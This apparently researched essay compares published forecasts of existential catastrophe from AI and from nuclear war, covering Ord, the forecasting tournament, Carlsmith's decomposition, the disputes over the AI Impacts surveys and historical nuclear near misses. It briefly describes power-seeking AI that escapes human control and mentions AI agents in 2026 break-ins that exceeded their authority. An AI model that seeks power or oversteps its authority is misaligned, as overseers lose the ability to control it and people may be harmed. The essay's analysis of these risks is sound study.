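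In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human aims, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 6 from all causes. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A permanent loss of control to AI would count even if people survived, but a nuclear war that killed a billion people would not if the survivors eventually rebuilt. His 1 in 1,000 is therefore not an estimate of how likely nuclear war is. Ord's ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk is 100 to 1 and the superforecasters' is about 5 to 1, although Hadshar writes that they agree on the ratio.

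### What has changed since 2022

These estimates are dated, because the tournament's forecasters last revised them a month before ChatGPT appeared. Although *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) is more recent and peer-reviewed, it reports the results of the same tournament.

Some of the shorter-term predictions can now be checked against events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which AI experts had given a probability of 8.6 percent and superforecasters 2.3 percent.

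AI solved mathematics problems sooner than expected, which is some reason to distrust the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk. In a follow-up survey, they raised their median for human extinction by 2100 from about 0.2 to 1 percent when told to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. If they now expected such AI soon, their own reasoning would probably lead them to a higher figure. But faster progress in mathematics doesn't show that AI is more likely to kill people. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no relation to their views on long-term risk.

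Newer forecasts come from different people. In March 2026, users of the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, according to a revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). AI accounted for about 3 of those 5 percentage points. Experts in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* considered a conflict between Russia and NATO the most likely cause of a nuclear catastrophe. They estimated that if a catastrophe happened, there would be a 26 percent chance that this conflict had caused it.

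### Eighty years without a nuclear attack

Nuclear forecasters can start from a historical record in which no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but they disagree about what to count. Some tournament participants took the past rate of nuclear catastrophes to be zero, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted one or two attacks in 77 years, and still others excluded the Second World War as exceptional. One team found that such choices could change the estimate tenfold or more.

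Even when people agree that the count is zero, we can learn little from it about a small yearly probability. If the chance of a nuclear attack is p each year, the chance of 80 years without one is (1 − p)⁸⁰. The table is based on the assumption that p stays the same and that one year doesn't affect the next.

| Chance of an attack each year | Chance of 80 years without one | Chance of at least one from 2027 to 2100 |
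|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 92 percent | 7 percent |
| 1 percent | 45 percent | 52 percent |
| 3 percent | 9 percent | 90 percent |

Eighty years without a nuclear attack rules out very little. That record would be unsurprising in either of the first two rows, yet one row implies that an attack this century is unlikely and the other implies that it is slightly more likely than not. Some forecasters used a shortcut called the rule of three. If something hasn't happened in n years, its yearly probability is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. For 80 years the limit is 3.75 percent a year, which would mean a 94 percent chance of an attack by 2100.

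Forecasters also look at near misses, such as the Soviet false alarm of 1983. In November 1979, a training program's simulated Soviet attack appeared on American commanders' live screens. In 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships put pressure on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the captain wanted to fire it until another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, objected.

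To turn such cases into a probability, a forecaster has to guess how close each came to war. Suppose there were ten near misses in 80 years. If each had a 1 percent chance of ending in nuclear war and they continued at the same rate, the chance of war by 2100 would be about 9 percent. If each had a 10 percent chance, it would be about 61 percent. Both guesses fit the record, because even at 10 percent each, there would be a 35 percent chance that all ten ended safely. The number of near misses is also uncertain, since governments may be keeping some secret. Someone who thinks these alarms ended safely because the safeguards worked will draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same list.

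### What estimates of AI risk are based on

There is no list of comparable near misses for AI. The break-ins of 2026 show that AI agents can exceed their authority, but none came close to killing large numbers of people. A long safe record would also be less informative for AI than for nuclear weapons. Missiles can do roughly what they could in 1985, but developers keep replacing AI systems, so a model from three years ago is a poor guide to the next one.

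Forecasters do better with dangers that have happened several times. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters with a strong record, estimated the chance that a natural pandemic would kill at least a million people within about a decade. They could start from four such pandemics in the past hundred years, which implies a chance of about a third. Their individual estimates ranged from 10 to 30 percent, a factor of three. Earlier published estimates of extinction or a similar catastrophe from nuclear war, which the Forecasting Research Institute collected, ranged from 0.005 to 1.58 percent, a factor of about 300. For AI, the estimates that Hadshar lists ranged from 0.0005 to 10 percent, a factor of 20,000. Somewhat different definitions and dates explain part of the spread, but people evidently disagree far more when they have fewer past cases to count.

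One way to estimate AI risk is to break it into steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered AI systems that can plan and might seek power, and asked what could happen by 2070. He gave these probabilities, each assuming that the steps before it had happened:

- 65 percent that building such systems becomes possible and affordable
- 80 percent that people have strong incentives to build and deploy them
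- 40 percent that safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive
- 65 percent that some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause great damage, such as more than $1 trillion in total

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 14 percent. The calculation makes it easy to see where someone disagrees, but each input is still a judgment. If the third were 10 percent instead of 40, the result would fall to about 3 percent. Hadshar also lists Carlsmith's 14 percent beside forecasts of events that kill a tenth of humanity, but it is the probability of a trillion dollars of damage, which need not kill anyone. Carlsmith's estimate for an existential catastrophe was 5 percent.

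Other estimates come without any published steps. Evan Hubinger, for example, puts the risk at more than 10 percent within a decade, a figure that Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* also reported. He may know things about Anthropic's coming models that outsiders don't, but his estimate is one researcher's judgment, and it is more than 300 times the superforecasters' estimate of 0.03 percent by 2050.

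Other experts share Hubinger's worry. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, who puts the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" at 10 to 25 percent. The paper argues for a treaty, which is a reason to quote worried experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports views ranging from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99 percent to Yann LeCun's view that the risk is practically zero.

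### Disputes over surveys of AI researchers

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 AI researchers to take a survey, and 2,778 did. Half of the respondents put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5 percent or more. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines then reported that researchers saw a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

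The article also reports criticisms of the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, refused to take part because he thought the questions took the viewpoint of people who already feared extinction. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the survey didn't specify how people would die. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face objected that AI Impacts left out conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that busy senior researchers would ignore the invitation, as she did. Others pointed to funding from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as a major threat to humanity.

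Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. She said that she had written at length on the arguments against expecting extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary widely. Her team had also invited more people and added conferences after complaints about earlier surveys. According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), the invitations in the 2022 round did not mention AI risk, and most respondents were offered money so that worried people would not be the only ones to answer.

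The funding is a reason to check the questions, but it doesn't show that the answers are wrong. Dietterich's point about assumptions is stronger. If a researcher puts the risk at 5 percent assuming such machines will exist, but thinks there is only an even chance that they will, the researcher's overall estimate is 2.5 percent. Journalists who report the 5 percent without the assumption double that estimate.

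Small changes in wording also affect the estimates. In 2022, AI Impacts asked two questions about the probability of extinction or a similar loss of power. The median answer was 5 percent for the broader question and 10 percent for the one covering only cases in which people failed to control advanced AI, although the narrower outcome cannot be more likely. Different respondents answered the two questions, so chance may explain some of the gap. In a separate survey of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold, according to a comment on the institute's announcement. An institute employee replied that experts were probably less susceptible, but nobody had tested how much less.

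The tournament also had selection problems. About 42 percent of its experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out. Selection could instead make a sample less worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were the least worried, though its survey doesn't show whether learning about the risks makes people worry or people who already worry read more about them.

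### Which estimates are about breadth

Almost none of these numbers measures the danger from how widely AI is deployed. The 2022 language researchers came closest, because they judged a statement about decisions made by AI. But that statement concerns how much control AI has, and a single system that advised on missile launches would satisfy it as well as thousands of systems in hospitals and banks. Carlsmith's estimate includes deployment but doesn't depend on how many activities use AI. Hubinger's warning is mainly about what future systems could do.

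The tournament's participants discussed the breadth of AI deployment. Some expected people to give AI control over critical systems because it would be more efficient, and others expected people to refuse because it would be dangerous. One team mentioned energy, the internet, food supplies and finance. But the forecasters gave only one number for AI as a whole, so we can't tell how much weight they gave to these systems.

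Two forecasters could both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent for different reasons. The first might fear failures in power grids and food supplies, and lower the estimate to 1 percent if governments kept AI out of them. The second might fear a superintelligence in one laboratory, and keep the estimate at 5 percent despite that restriction. A survey could distinguish them by asking each person to forecast the risk if AI ran most vital services without approval, and again if equally capable AI only gave advice. The difference would show how much of the risk that person attributes to deployment. A third forecast, with AI in control of only one vital service, would help separate the effect of breadth from the effect of control.
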